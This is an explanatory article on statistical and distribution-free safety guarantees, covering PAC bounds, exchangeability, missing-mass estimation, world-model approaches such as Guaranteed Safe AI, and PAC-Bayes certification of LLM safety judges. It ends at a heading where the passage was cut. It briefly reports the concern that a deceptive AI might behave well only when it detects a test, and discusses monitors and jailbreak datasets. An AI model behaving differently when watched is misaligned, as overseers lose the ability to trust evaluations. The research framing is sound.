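# Statistical and Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees and the Assumptions They Rely On

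## What is a statistical safety guarantee?

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a system will cause harm, calculated from a sample of the system's behaviour and stated with a level of confidence. Most such guarantees come from three families of methods. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds put an upper limit on a failure rate. Conformal prediction puts a set of plausible outcomes around each forecast and controls how often the true outcome falls outside the set. In the scenario approach, engineers choose a design that works under every one of a batch of sampled conditions, then calculate an upper limit on the chance that it will fail under a new condition. An older kind of assurance, mathematical proof, starts from a written description of the world and cannot cover anything the description leaves out. Much of the appeal of sampling is that it doesn't require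 such a description.

Suppose a small grocery delivery robot has made 3,000 test trips along city pavements without a collision. Its makers want to tell the city council something more exact about its safety, and their statistician proposes the statement "with 95% confidence, at most one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision." This section explains what that statement means, and the later discussion of PAC bounds shows how to calculate the figure from the 3,000 trips.

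Real robots have records of this sort. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that a delivery robot and a city bus collided on 26 October 2026, injuring several people. Tallinn's transport company said that the robot had entered the junction against a red light. The manufacturer, Starship Technologies, responded that its robots had already crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mehrere Verletzte*, 2026).

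### The parts of the claim

The *trial* is the unit counted for the guarantee, here one trip. The choice of trial determines what the guarantee covers. The 3,000 trips are a large sample of trips, but they all come from one city. To extend the guarantee to a second city, the makers would need a sample in which each trial is a city, and they have data from only one city.

In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify policies (the rules by which trained systems choose their actions) that must handle many tasks. Each task is a whole environment with its own dynamics and goals. Their method samples tasks, then samples runs within each task. Their worked example uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs in each. Doing all 250,000 runs in a single task would give a very precise estimate of performance in that task but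 almost no information about how performance varies across tasks.

The *harm predicate* is the rule, fixed in advance, that labels each outcome harmful or harmless. For the robot, the rule is whether a collision occurred. Other rules combine several conditions. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026), a test landing counts as safe only if it satisfies every touchdown constraint. A rule that is too narrow can miss injuries. In Tallinn, the passengers fell because the driver braked hard to avoid the robot. If the bus had stopped a metre sooner, up to nine people might still have had the same injuries, but a rule about collisions alone would have labelled the trip harmless.

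The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in harm. Test trips give evidence about this rate, but nobody can observe it directly. The guarantee does not put the rate at zero. A fleet that makes 5,000 trips a day at a failure rate of one in 1,000 will have about five collisions a day, and the guarantee will still be true. If the 4,000 Tallinn crossings had been a proper statistical sample, they would have supported a limit of about one failure in 1,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. One failure after 4,000 successes is well within that limit, so the crash would not have contradicted it, although it does show that a clean record does not rule out a crash.

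The 95% *confidence* describes how often the method produces a correct limit. People often misread it as the chance that the next trip goes well, which is at least 99.9% if the bound is right. If a hundred teams each tested the same robot on their own 3,000 trips and calculated a limit the same way, on average at least 95 of them would get a correct limit. The others would see fewer collisions than the robot's true failure rate would usually produce, so their limits would be too low. No team could tell from its own data whether this had happened. For a test with no collisions, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above one in 1,000, the chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision would be less than 5%.

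Schnitzer and colleagues interpret "probably" in "probably approximately correct" as the confidence, which is a probability over the sampled tasks and runs, and "approximately" as the risk that remains on the next task even when the bound holds.

A success rate alone is also nearly useless because it doesn't show how much confidence it justifies. The landing study points out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give an observed rate of 100%, but the second result is much stronger grounds for relying on that rate. Under the delivery robot's method, 10 clean trips would support a limit of only about one collision in four trips, while 200 would support a limit of about one in 67.

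A robot can be safe even if its computed bound is false. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) makes this distinction for control policies that must pass a statistical test before promotion to real use. The test level limits how often the computed bound lies below the true cost. A wrongful promotion also requires the true cost to exceed the permitted limit. Suppose the council tolerates one collision in 500 trips, the makers give a bound of one in 1,000, and the robot's true rate is one in 800. The bound is false, but the robot is still within the council's limit. Wrongful promotions are therefore at most as frequent as false bounds, and may be much rarer.

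### What the sample and the future must share

All of this assumes that the test trips are evidence about later trips. The 3,000 results do not establish that assumption, which statisticians make in stronger and weaker forms.

The strongest common form is that the observations are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Rolls of a die are the standard example, because each face has the same chance on every roll and the result of one roll does not change the chances on the next. For the robot, i.i.d. trips would mean that the circumstances of each trip (the route, the hour, the weather, the people on the pavement) are drawn from one unchanging pool, and that no trip has any bearing on another.

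*Exchangeability* is the weaker assumption that the observations, past and future together, are equally probable in any order. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines it as the condition that every permutation of the sequence $(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ has the same joint distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. The chance that the second card is an ace is 4/52 before anyone looks at the first, but drops to 3/51 once the first is known to be an ace. The cards are still exchangeable because the order doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. For example, an ace followed by a king has the same probability as a king followed by an ace, 4/52 × 4/51.

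The robot's makers could similarly shuffle a list of 10,000 past orders and send the robot out on the first 3,000. Order number 3,001 on the shuffled list is then exchangeable with the ones before it, as far as the choice of orders goes. The shuffle doesn't make an order that a customer places next year exchangeable with them, because that order wasn't on the list.

*Stationarity* is a weaker assumption still. It requires the process that produces the data to keep the same probabilities over time, so that any stretch of the sequence has the same joint distribution as an equally long stretch that starts earlier or later. Weather that persists from day to day can be stationary without being exchangeable. Suppose that each day repeats the weather of the day before with probability 0.8, and that half of all days are wet in the long run. These probabilities never change, so the process is stationary.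 But the sequence wet, wet, dry, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, while wet, dry, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The second sequence has the same number of wet and dry days in a different order, yet it is sixteen times less likely. Even in a climate that never changes, 3,000 robot trips made in one dry fortnight therefore carry much less information about the year than 3,000 trips spread across it.

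Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and every exchangeable sequence is stationary. The cards and the weather show that neither implication runs backwards.

Many of these guarantees are called *distribution-free*, which means that they hold whatever the distribution is, provided the sample and the future share it. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that conformal prediction does not require the distribution to be smooth or belong to a named family, the underlying prediction model to be good, or the sample to reach a minimum size. The robot's collisions might cluster in one badly lit alley or spread evenly over the map, and its makers need not know which. Despite the name, the distribution must still stay the same, so a guarantee based on test trips in summer may not hold for a service that opens in January.

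Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, attach the same proviso to a similar example. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, they allow the conclusion that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only in the "same operating domain". (Even so, a million clean miles would support that figure at only about 63% confidence. At 95% the limit is about three failures per million miles.)

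### World models and closure

The alternative to sampling is to use a *world model*, an explicit description of what can happen and how a system's actions lead to outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases for powerful AI systems to be based on such models. They combine the model with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

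Proofs of this kind already exist for robots much like the one in the example. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to show that a ground robot under a certain control rule never runs into a stationary obstacle. Under the rule, the robot may accelerate along a new path only while its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

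$$v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest possible delay before its next decision. The first two terms give the ground it covers in the worst case, in which it accelerates as hard as it can until that decision. The last is the distance it then needs to brake to a halt from its higher speed. For a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1.5 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides ten times a second, the sum is about one metre.

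For moving obstacles, a further theorem guarantees that the robot will be stationary in any collision. Its only assumptions about the obstacles are that they move continuously and no faster than a known maximum speed.

The proof covers every possible run of the model, of which there are infinitely many, so no number of test trips could match it. Within the model, the probability of failure is zero rather than one in 1,000. But the proof rules out collisions only "as long as the robot fits to the model", and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic.

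Suppose the delivery robot's makers write a similar proof. They list obstacles (pedestrians, dogs, bicycles, prams, parked cars and bollards), describe how each one appears to the sensors and how fast it can move, and correctly prove that the robot never hits anything on the list. If the robot then comes to a sheet of clean glass, which isn't on the list, we can't infer from the proof whether a collision is likely.

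The glass example is realistic. In March 2026 a Coco Robotics delivery robot broke a panel of a Chicago bus shelter. The company called it the first collision with such a structure in more than 1 million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

Every list is incomplete, which does no harm as long as people remember that. *Closure* is the mistake of treating a set of possibilities as complete, so that anything outside it gets no weight. The robot's makers do this when they shorten "never hits anything on the list" to "never hits anything" in their report to the council.

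On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, nearly caused a disaster by signalling a large missile attack when its radar was reflecting off the rising moon. The designers had not foreseen this. Nobody had proved the system correct, but *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof would not have helped. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and people base both on the same model. If that model omits the moon, the program and specification can agree perfectly even though neither accounts for it.

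The moonrise was a *novel event*, meaning an event of a kind that neither the sample nor the designers' descriptions contain. Whether an event is novel therefore depends on how finely events are sorted into kinds. Red lights must have been familiar to everyone who worked on the Tallinn robot. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that Starship blamed a combination of darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, a faulty light sensor, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from where the robot stood. That combination may never have happened before, so the event could count as novel if the kind is defined that narrowly.

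Sampling has the advantage that it can account for obstacles nobody thought to list. If a glass shelter stands on one of the test routes, the count includes whether the robot hits it, even if nobody had thought of glass. But a shelter that the city puts up after the last test trip is missing from the 3,000 results, just as it was missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues place systems with no world model at Level 0, the bottom of their scale, arguing that the assumptions about the world are still there, implicit in the training data and the implementation. Does sampling remove the gap that a model-based proof leaves, or does it move it from the list of obstacles into the sample?

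## Can sampling replace a model of the world?

The best argument that sampling removes the gap is that the 3,000 test trips took place on real streets, so the bound on the collision rate covers unforeseen obstacles too.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can also estimate how often the robot will meet a new kind of obstacle. Suppose the makers log the closest obstacle on each of 3,000 trips, and 30 kinds appear in the log exactly once. The estimated chance that the closest obstacle on the next trip will be of a kind not yet in the log is 30/3,000, or 1%.

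Good (1953) published this method in *The population frequencies of species* and credited the formula to Alan Turing. McAllester and Schapire (2000) write in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The cipher's operators picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order, and they tended to open the book at the same places. Turing had a sample of their earlier picks and wanted to know how likely the current pick was to be among them.

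The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds that are absent from the sample. The makers can estimate it from the log. Suppose they set aside one of the 3,000 entries at random. Exactly 30 entries are of a kind that appears nowhere else in the log, so there is a 1% chance that the entry set aside is of a kind not found among the other 2,999. If the trips are independent draws from one distribution, the trip set aside is statistically no different from a future trip. So 1% is also a fair estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new kind, which is the missing mass. The estimate is very slightly too high on average, because the next trip follows 3,000 others and not 2,999, but McAllester and Schapire show that this bias is at most $1/m$ for $m$ trips, which here is a thirtieth of a percentage point.

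Chance can push the estimate much further off. Let $G_0$ be the fraction of entries whose kind appears only once, and $M_0$ the true missing mass. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$M_0 \le G_0 + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The constants come from three ways the sample could be unrepresentative. Rare kinds (those with a probability of at most $1/m$) may have more unseen probability than expected, which adds $\sqrt{2}$. More common kinds may be missing from the sample by chance, which adds $\sqrt{3}$. The number of kinds seen once may also be unusually low, which adds another $\sqrt{2}$. The proof assigns each a third of the error probability $\delta$.

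At 95% confidence, the robot's bound is 1% plus a margin of 16.8 percentage points, or 17.8%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 850,000 trips. The typical error is much smaller than the 16.8-point margin. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the estimator's mean squared error by about $0.617/n$ for $n$ observations, whatever the distribution. With 3,000 trips, the typical error is therefore at most about 1.4 points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of an error above 6.5 points is then at most 5%, which would lower the bound to roughly 7.5%.

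These limits hold for any distribution, but they control only the absolute error, and a small absolute error can still be many times the probability of a rare hazard. A kind of obstacle that turns up once in 10,000 trips has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000. If every kind in the log had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero despite the hazard. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass guarantees that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1.

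The estimate also depends on how the makers sort obstacles. If the log records only "moving" or "fixed", no kind will appear just once and the estimate will be zero. If it records the breed and colour of every dog, almost every entry will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The makers don't have to list the kinds in advance, but they do have to decide whether two obstacles are of the same kind. The restriction to one obstacle per trip is easier to drop. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers observations that show several kinds at once. The missing mass then becomes the expected number of new kinds per trip.

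The makers may care only about some new obstacles, since most are harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies the same calculation to "interesting" items alone. For the robot, these might be obstacles that its sensors failed to detect. If three of the 30 kinds went undetected, the estimated chance of meeting another such kind on the next trip would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The makers need a test to apply to each obstacle after the trip, but they don't need a list of undetectable obstacles.

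None of this guarantees that the robot handles new kinds of obstacles well. Suppose that its collision rate is correctly limited to one in 1,000 trips, and that 1% of trips involve a new kind of obstacle. The robot could collide on one in ten of those trips and on no others, and still be within the limit. The collision-free record is some evidence against this, since it includes the robot's first encounter with every kind of obstacle in the log. But the guarantee limits the average collision rate over all trips, not the rate on the unusual trips that concern people who worry about unforeseen events.

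### The case for a written model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can produce a numerical limit, but they doubt the assumptions behind it will hold for very capable AI. They expect such systems to create unprecedented situations, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should reflect the risks society is willing to take, and the verifier can provide either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

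Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are "implicit in the training data" and in the implementation |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on the credence it gives to models written by people |
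| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A guarantee based only on the 3,000 trips belongs at Level 0. Level 5 also has no world model, but its guarantee omits no possibility because the specification holds in every possible world. The delivery robot could never reach Level 5, because in some possible worlds a lorry hits it while it stands still.

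Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of every relevant effect, which seems to invite the assumption that nothing outside the model can happen. They soften this demand by asking for conservative over-approximation where feasible, which means that the model should allow for more than can really happen. For example, the proof by Mitsch and colleagues about moving obstacles assumes a maximum speed but doesn't list kinds of obstacle, so it covers a runaway shopping trolley within that speed even if nobody thought of one. A written model can therefore cover events its designers never imagined, as long as they fit its general assumptions. An electric scooter above the maximum speed would not fit them, and neither would glass that the robot's sensors can't detect.

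### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved in the model will hold in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

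Nobody can calculate from a model alone how often it is wrong, but a sample could supply this figure, $\epsilon$. Suppose the makers prove that the robot never hits any kind of obstacle in its log. A collision then requires a new kind, so the chance of a collision on the next trip is at most the missing mass, which the McAllester–Schapire bound limits to 17.8%. Counting collisions on the same 3,000 trips gives a limit of 0.1%, under the same assumption of independent trips. This limit is much lower because the count includes how the robot fared with obstacles that were new to it, while combining the proof with the missing-mass bound means treating every new obstacle as a collision.

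As a further reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the AI systems people fear most are ones that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a reason to expect that accurate models can exist, but not that people will be able to check them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead.

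Their most general reply is that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument for Levels 3 and 4, where experts can read and dispute the assumptions, but it is much weaker for lower levels. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current learned models predict well but often don't include operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty or safety constraints. The assumptions behind a Level 1 simulator may therefore be as hard to see as those behind a set of test trips.

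Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that neither testing nor a formal description of the world can close the gap between a model and the real environment. Some conditions are too dangerous or costly to test, and others arise only after deployment. A formal description is itself another model, and adding detail extends what it covers but still leaves something out. They make an exception for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a model can include all of them. Even then, the proof covers only the arithmetic, not what happens if the chip overheats.

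Defenders add a safeguard in case the model is wrong. The British government's research agency ARIA funds a programme to develop this approach, and the programme's plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), includes monitors that check whether observations still fit the model. A guarantee relative to a model is still useful, and a monitor can check whether the model holds, so critics are too harsh when they object that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. But the word "guaranteed" then overstates what the proof alone can show.

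Researchers have been slow to demonstrate progress on the world models themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct". ARIA's programme has also changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that there was less reason to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems because general ones had improved so quickly. Ammann reports that £18 million went instead to tools for modelling and proof, and that the programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Neither document attributes the change to the difficulty of world models. Still, software is a good place to start, because engineers can write down far more of what affects a program than of what affects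 a robot on a pavement.

### Using many models at once

A system can also weigh many world models without relying on any one of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to derive a limit on the probability of harm. Each candidate model, called a theory, gives probabilities for the observations and for harm after any proposed action. Every theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 to get the posterior weights.

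Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The average of their predictions of harm will be too low if the person who is right belongs to a worried minority. The most pessimistic prediction would always be a safe upper limit, but using it would let one member with an absurd theory block every action. Bengio and colleagues instead take the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain plausible. The system ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.

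Suppose $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm probability among the theories kept is at least as high as the true one, for every action and at every time. The proof rests on the fact that the true theory generated the data, so its weight rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The observations don't have to be independent, because a theory can describe how they depend on one another. (For independent observations there is a simpler version, which holds once there are enough of them, but the theorem doesn't give the number.)

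For example, suppose four theories about traffic at a junction start with a weight of 0.25 each, and the data change their weights to 70%, 25%, 4.8% and 0.2%. Under these theories, the chance of a collision if the robot crosses now is 0.01%, 0.1%, 5% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is about 0.4%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. At 0.012, the system drops only the last theory, and the limit is 5%.

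Suppose the makers had instead started with 1,000 equally weighted theories, and the data had reduced the weights of the other 996 to almost zero. For the same confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005. The theory that predicts a 60% chance of collision would then be kept, and the limit would rise to 60%. Starting with more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also makes the system more cautious.

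Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to one, because the safeguard rarely intervened. The game's hidden rule was always one of the 1,024 possibilities the system considered, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true rule is not among them.

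That is the case that matters for closure. The system updates weights by multiplication, so a theory with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. If the true theory is absent, the weight settles on the theories closest to it, which may all underestimate the risk of harm. More experience won't necessarily help. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that an agent with a wrong set of models can settle into behaviour that produces data supporting its mistake. Bengio and colleagues list doing without a single complete and correct theory as an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is later work on an AI trained only to make predictions. The paper states its safety result relative to the posterior, not the true probabilities, and excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack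 of data.

Counting collisions involves no candidate theories, so it doesn't need one of them to be true. The makers also don't have to list every possible outcome, which nobody could do. But both the collision limit and the missing mass assume that the next trip is drawn from the same distribution as the first 3,000. The missing mass covers obstacles that were in the city during the tests but didn't turn up, not the glass shelter that the city puts up afterwards. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on whether assuming an unchanged distribution is itself a kind of closure.

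## How do PAC bounds and conformal prediction work?

The robot makers' limit of one collision in 1,000 trips comes from a calculation short enough to do by hand. Let $p$ be the true chance that a trip ends in a collision, so that each trip is clean with probability $1-p$. If the trips are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is

$$(1-p)\times(1-p)\times\cdots\times(1-p) = (1-p)^n.$$

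A dangerous robot would rarely produce a clean record. At a true rate of one collision in 500 trips, the chance of 3,000 clean trips is about 0.25%. At one in 1,000 it is 4.97%, and at one in 3,000 it is 37%. For 95% confidence, the statistician rejects every rate that would give the clean record a chance below 5%. The highest rate left solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

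This limit is the simplest PAC bound. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 trips, the exact limit is one in 1,002.

Multiplying the trips' probabilities assumes that the trips are independent. Suppose the makers ran 100 trips a day for 30 days without a collision, but collisions depend entirely on the day's conditions, so that on a bad day every trip ends in one. Their log would look the same as if the trips were independent, but it would hold only 30 separate trials instead of 3,000. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^{30}$, where $p$ is now the share of bad days, and the limit on $p$ rises to 9.5%.

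Raising the confidence level makes the limit only moderately higher. From the same 3,000 trips, the makers could claim a limit of one in 652 at 99% confidence, or one in 435 at 99.9%. Lowering the limit takes far more data, because a limit ten times lower at the same confidence requires ten times as many clean trips.

When a test includes failures, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing so few failures falls to 5%. With one collision in 3,000 trips, the limit is about one in 630, and the makers would need about 4,740 trips in total, with no second collision, to get back to one in 1,000. Statistical software often reports a two-sided version, which allows 2.5% for error in each direction. For 3,000 trips without a collision, its upper limit is one in 814 rather than one in 1,000, so two teams with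 identical records can publish different limits.

The makers also have to count every test they ran. Suppose a collision on trip 1,200 leads them to change the software and restart the test. A new version that is slightly more dangerous than the limit allows still has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If they tested fourteen such versions, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one passed, and the council would see only the passing version's clean record.

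### The cost of small rates

One collision in 1,000 trips may be tolerable for a slow robot that carries groceries, but not for an airliner. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the target for flight-critical software of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on a single aircraft.

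Littlewood and Strigini also explain the difficulty without using confidence levels. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failing. Similarly, the robot's 3,000 clean trips would justify an even chance that the next 3,000 are all clean. Testing therefore supports claims about periods roughly as long as the test. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good development practice or the record of earlier products, could not make up the difference for targets this strict.

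The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

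Those figures only show that the rate is below a ceiling. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. All of these miles would have to come from the same software, or from versions that engineers have good reason to treat as equally safe.

### Learned models and PAC-Bayes bounds

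The zero-failure bound assumes that the makers settled on the robot's software before the test. Machine learning usually breaks this condition, because developers choose a model because it does well on the examples they have. Suppose the makers try 1,000 versions of the software on the same 3,000 simulated trips and keep one that had no collisions. Even if every version had a true collision rate slightly above one in 1,000 trips, they could still expect almost 50 versions to finish the test without a collision.

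They can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the versions in advance. If each version gets 0.005%, the chance that any of the 1,000 limits is false is still at most 5%, however similar the versions are. The limit for a version with a clean record then rises from one in 1,002 to one in 303.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea to very large sets of models by dividing the 5% unequally. Before seeing the data, the developers give each possible model a prior weight, which sets its share of the 5%. Poorly chosen weights only loosen the limit, whereas in the method of Bengio and colleagues they can make it invalid.

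One common choice gives more weight to models with short descriptions. A model that takes $b$ bits to describe gets a weight of $2^{-b}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most one, provided that no description is the beginning of another. For a clean record, each bit adds about 0.69 to the 3 in $3/n$. A version of the robot's software with a 100-bit description would have a limit of about 2.4% after 3,000 clean trips.

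A modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, so a full description would be far too long. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid this by describing only what the model learned from the examples used for the guarantee. They certify AI judges, which are language models that label another model's output safe or unsafe. They freeze an existing judge and train a small *adaptor*, a set of extra numbers that adjusts the judge to new safety rules. The frozen judge adds nothing to the description because its developers fixed it without using those examples.

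Let $\hat r$ be the judge's error rate on $n$ labelled examples, $r$ its true error rate, and $B$ the length of the adaptor's description in bits, including a few bits that record the length itself. With 95% confidence,

$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r} \;\le\; \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{0.05}}{n}.$$

The left side measures how far the true rate is from the observed rate, and the limit is the largest $r$ that satisfies the inequality. If the judge made no errors, the left side reduces to $-\ln(1-r)$, and the result has the same form as the zero-failure bound.

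Most of the work went into making $B$ small. The most compact adaptor has between one and four trainable numbers for each layer of the network. Lamb and colleagues round these to a few bits each, then use one common scale to convert them back, instead of a separate scale for every layer. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the common scale cut the description from 576 bits to 80. They tested five judges on four public collections of labelled examples:

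| Collection | Examples used for the limit | Error rate on separate test examples | Certified limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

With 300,000 examples the limit is close to the measured error rate, but with 792 it is about twice as high. Even the best limit allows the judge to be wrong about one output in six. Letting a harmful answer through and blocking a harmless one count equally toward the error rate, so a low rate doesn't show that the judge catches most harmful answers.

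The short description also makes the judge less accurate, even though it improves the guarantee. On BeaverTails, a standard adaptor had an error rate of 14.0–14.6% on test examples, 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than the compact one's. But the standard adaptor's description ran to at least 0.8 million bits, and its certified limit was 100%, which rules nothing out.

Developers can often get an equally good bound by setting some examples aside and testing the finished judge on them. Those examples weren't used to select the judge, so the bound doesn't need to include the description length. In the experiments, this test gave a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes once developers held back about 10% of the two smaller collections, or about 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three percentage points of each other. PAC-Bayes helps most when labelled examples are so scarce that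 developers need nearly all of them for training.

Both kinds of limit apply only under the conditions that produced the examples. Lamb and colleagues require the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure (how it picks each word), system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and distribution of user prompts to stay the same after certification. The prompts may be hostile, as in Egida, which consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers.

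The Egida answers came from ten different models, so the limit applies to that mixture and not to any single model. A company that rewrites its system prompt needs a new certificate. If the judge stays the same, the company only has to run it once over a new set of labelled examples, but someone has to label them, and in Egida five people labelled each answer.

### What counts as a trial for an AI agent?

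An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and sending messages. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that standard PAC bounds do not directly apply to agents, because each step depends on the steps before it. If an agent opens the wrong file at step 4, the next fifty steps may all build on the mistake.

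The log of an agent that completed 30 tasks of 100 steps each is therefore like the robot's record of 30 days with 100 trips each. It has 3,000 entries but perhaps only 30 independent trials. If the developers treat each task as a trial and no task had a failure, they can put an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of tasks that would have one.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that agents violate the i.i.d. assumption because the same instruction can lead to different plans. This objection is weaker, because varying results can still be i.i.d., as the rolls of a die are. Whole tasks can be i.i.d. if they come independently from one unchanging source and the agent starts each one afresh. An agent that carries memories between tasks would violate the assumption, since its behavior on the tenth task would depend on the first nine.

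A valid limit on errors in single steps can still allow errors in many long tasks. If at most one step in 1,000 goes wrong on average, up to one in five 200-step tasks could contain a bad step. Adding the 200 chances of error gives this upper limit, which holds whether or not the steps are independent.

Bensalem and colleagues use the same kind of addition for a system with three layers of safety checks. If each layer does its job in at least 99% of runs, all three do so in at least 97%, even if one model runs several layers and its mistakes spread across them. Estimating each layer's success rate is harder. Some statistical methods allow for dependence within a sequence, but Bensalem and colleagues note that nobody has yet extended them to tasks of varying length that pass through several different layers of checks.

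### Conformal prediction step by step

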